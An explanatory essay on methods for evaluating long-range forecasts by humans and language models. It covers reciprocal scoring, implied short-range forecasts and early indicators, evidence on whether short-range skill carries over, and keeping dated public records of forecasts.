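In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. This method can reward forecasters even on questions that will never resolve.

The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to look for the truth. Suppose three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if they know that one of them always does the careful modelling, and that anyone who does it reaches the same answer, the others can win only by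 doing it too.

This method can fail if the teams share a bias, since a forecaster who notices the bias still gains by predicting the biased answer. Someone with private information also has a reason to ignore it, because the other team may not have it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on answers, so the organisers should keep team membership secret.

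An experiment in June 2021 tested the incentive on 1,284 people who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group only in a random draw. The table shows each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations. Lower numbers are better.

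| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error of whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for predicting the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Both incentives clearly worked. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on the central forecasts and slightly but significantly worse (*p* = 0.03) on the whole range. The experiment shows that the method can motivate people to work on short-range questions with good data, but not that a panel's forecasts about the next century would be informative.

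In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated American deaths from Covid-19 with and without each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The researchers argue that the resulting recommendations still look sensible in hindsight, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government didn't adopt.

An evaluator could give a language model the same questions as a panel of human forecasters and score it by its distance from the panel's median, keeping the panel's answers secret until the model has replied. This score is only a proxy for accuracy, so a model that is better than the panel will lose points for disagreeing with it. Using other language models as the panel would be worse, because two copies of the same model will usually agree whether or not they are right.

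Organisers also need a way to find skilled forecasters for the panel. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise well-resourced organisers to start with thousands of people, ask them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the best 2%. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* offers a faster way to find skilled people, using a one-hour test. If the panel then forecasts events in 2050, its authority depends on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting.

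### Shorter deadlines and early indicators

A long-term forecast often implies a shorter-term one. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening every year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A five-year forecast *F* then implies a one-year forecast of 1 − (1 − *F*)^(1/5).

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 countries a 40% chance that its government's credit rating will fall within five years. With constant risk, the one-year forecast is 9.7%. But the same five-year forecast is also compatible with a risk that starts low and rises:

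| | Constant risk | Rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 9.7% | 2% |
| Year 2, if not yet downgraded | 9.7% | 4% |
| Year 3, if not yet downgraded | 9.7% | 8% |
| Year 4, if not yet downgraded | 9.7% | 14% |
| Year 5, if not yet downgraded | 9.7% | 20% |
| Within five years | 40% | 40% |
| Expected downgrades in year 1 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Chance of no downgrades in year 1 | 0.6% | 36% |

If no country is downgraded in the first year, that is strong evidence against the constant-risk forecast but consistent with the rising-risk one. (Both percentages assume that the countries are independent, which would be untrue in a global recession.) An evaluator who knows only the five-year forecast can't tell which of the two the forecaster had in mind, so they should also ask for the one-year probability. The first year's outcomes are evidence about the five-year forecast only to the extent that the risk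 in later years depends on the same factors as the risk in the first.

To avoid early-resolution bias, the evaluator must score all 50 countries at the end of the year, including those with no downgrade. The method also doesn't help much with very rare events, since even fewer of them occur within a one-year deadline.

People's forecasts for different deadlines often imply different yearly risks. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, collected forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They calculated what each forecaster's longer forecasts would be if the risk implied by the five-year forecast stayed constant. The actual forecasts differed from these by 8 percentage points on average. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for five years raised their longer forecasts by less than constant risk would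 require. For example, someone who gives 20% for five years and 40% for 25 years implies a yearly risk of 4.4% over the shorter period and 2.0% over the longer one. This may be a mistake, or the forecaster may expect the risk to fall. Either way, a good record on five-year forecasts is weak evidence that the same person's 25-year forecasts are accurate.

Some long-range questions, such as who will win the 2032 election, have no shorter version. An evaluator can instead ask about an early indicator, an event that would change the long-range forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a distant event a 20% chance and an indicator a 30% chance, and would raise the long-range forecast to 40% if the indicator happens. To be consistent, the forecaster must lower it to about 11% if the indicator doesn't happen, because 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 11.4% ≈ 20%. The indicator's outcome tests the 30% forecast, but not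 the claim that the indicator makes the distant event more likely. To test that claim, an evaluator needs similar past cases or expert judgment. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using reciprocal scoring to judge how informative indicator questions are.

Forecasts of quantities measured every month provide evidence sooner. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) scored models' forecasts of official economic figures against the Bloomberg consensus, which combines economists' forecasts. One day before publication, Qwen3-235B was close to the consensus, scoring −0.007 (90% interval −0.033 to 0.009), where zero matches the consensus, and GPT-5 scored −0.017. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than a simple statistical model. Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 swapped places when the paper used forecasts made at a different time before publication, so even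 a small change in horizon can alter a ranking. A model can also estimate last month's inflation well because it reads the news well, but that skill won't help it much in forecasting inflation in 2031.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

The best direct evidence comes from human forecasters, because language models are too new for their long-range forecasts to have resolved. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would become declared nuclear powers, and forecasts made in 1997 about which borders would change. By 2022, even the 25-year questions had resolved.

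| | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Average worsening per year of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists were better than non-specialists at forecasting nuclear weapons and did well even over 25 years. They had no advantage on borders, where accuracy also declined 2.5 times as fast. This fits the idea that long-range forecasts are more reliable on subjects where expertise already helps at short range.

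But the evidence is thin. The nuclear forecasts came from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The analysis treated 126 combinations of country, survey and horizon as separate cases, and the answer was "yes" in only ten. Those ten came from three countries, and Pakistan's 1998 tests, which followed India's, account for five of them. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against general conclusions. They compared groups of people, so their results don't show that the individuals with the best five-year scores also had the best 25-year scores.

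A larger project shows how little we can conclude from short-range results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, with deadlines as late as 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025.

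Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous people thought the rest of the century would be, so it gives no reason to trust the worried forecasters over the unworried, or the reverse. The people with the best short-range scores may still turn out to be the most accurate about 2100. One reason to doubt this is that individual forecasters did worse on average than a simple rule that nothing will change. Someone could therefore score well by expecting little change, and that habit is riskier over 80 years than over three.

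Almost all the evidence on language models so far comes from short-range forecasts. Good Judgment points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with the nearest deadlines.

### Keeping a record of open forecasts

Testing how well long-range forecasting works requires either starting an experiment and waiting at least ten years or scoring old forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked for old forecasts to score. Many were too vague to judge. Others were precise, but the information needed to check them was missing or unreliable, sometimes because an agency had stopped measuring the quantity.

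Developers and evaluators can spare their successors this problem by publishing forecasts now. Each entry should give the exact question, the probability, the date and the source that will be used to determine the answer, with a second source in case the first disappears. For a language model, it should also identify the version, the prompt, the tools and any market price included in its input. The record has to include every forecast, or a developer could later show only the successful ones. If a forecast must stay secret at first, its owner can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Once the forecast is released, anyone can check whether its text produces the same code, which would reveal any change.

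A dated record of a model's forecasts stays useful after the model is retired. The forecasts can't contain leaked outcomes if their dates are genuine, and future evaluators can apply scoring methods that don't exist yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. If someone saves a model's answers to all of them today, evaluators can test, once the questions resolve, whether the model's consistency predicted its accuracy several years ahead.

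ForecastBench has already started such a record, since its forecasts are public and many have distant deadlines. The first three-year forecasts, from July 2024, will resolve in July 2027, the five-year ones in 2029 and the ten-year ones in 2034. Evaluators can then check whether the superforecasters and models that did best in the first few months also did best on the long-range forecasts.
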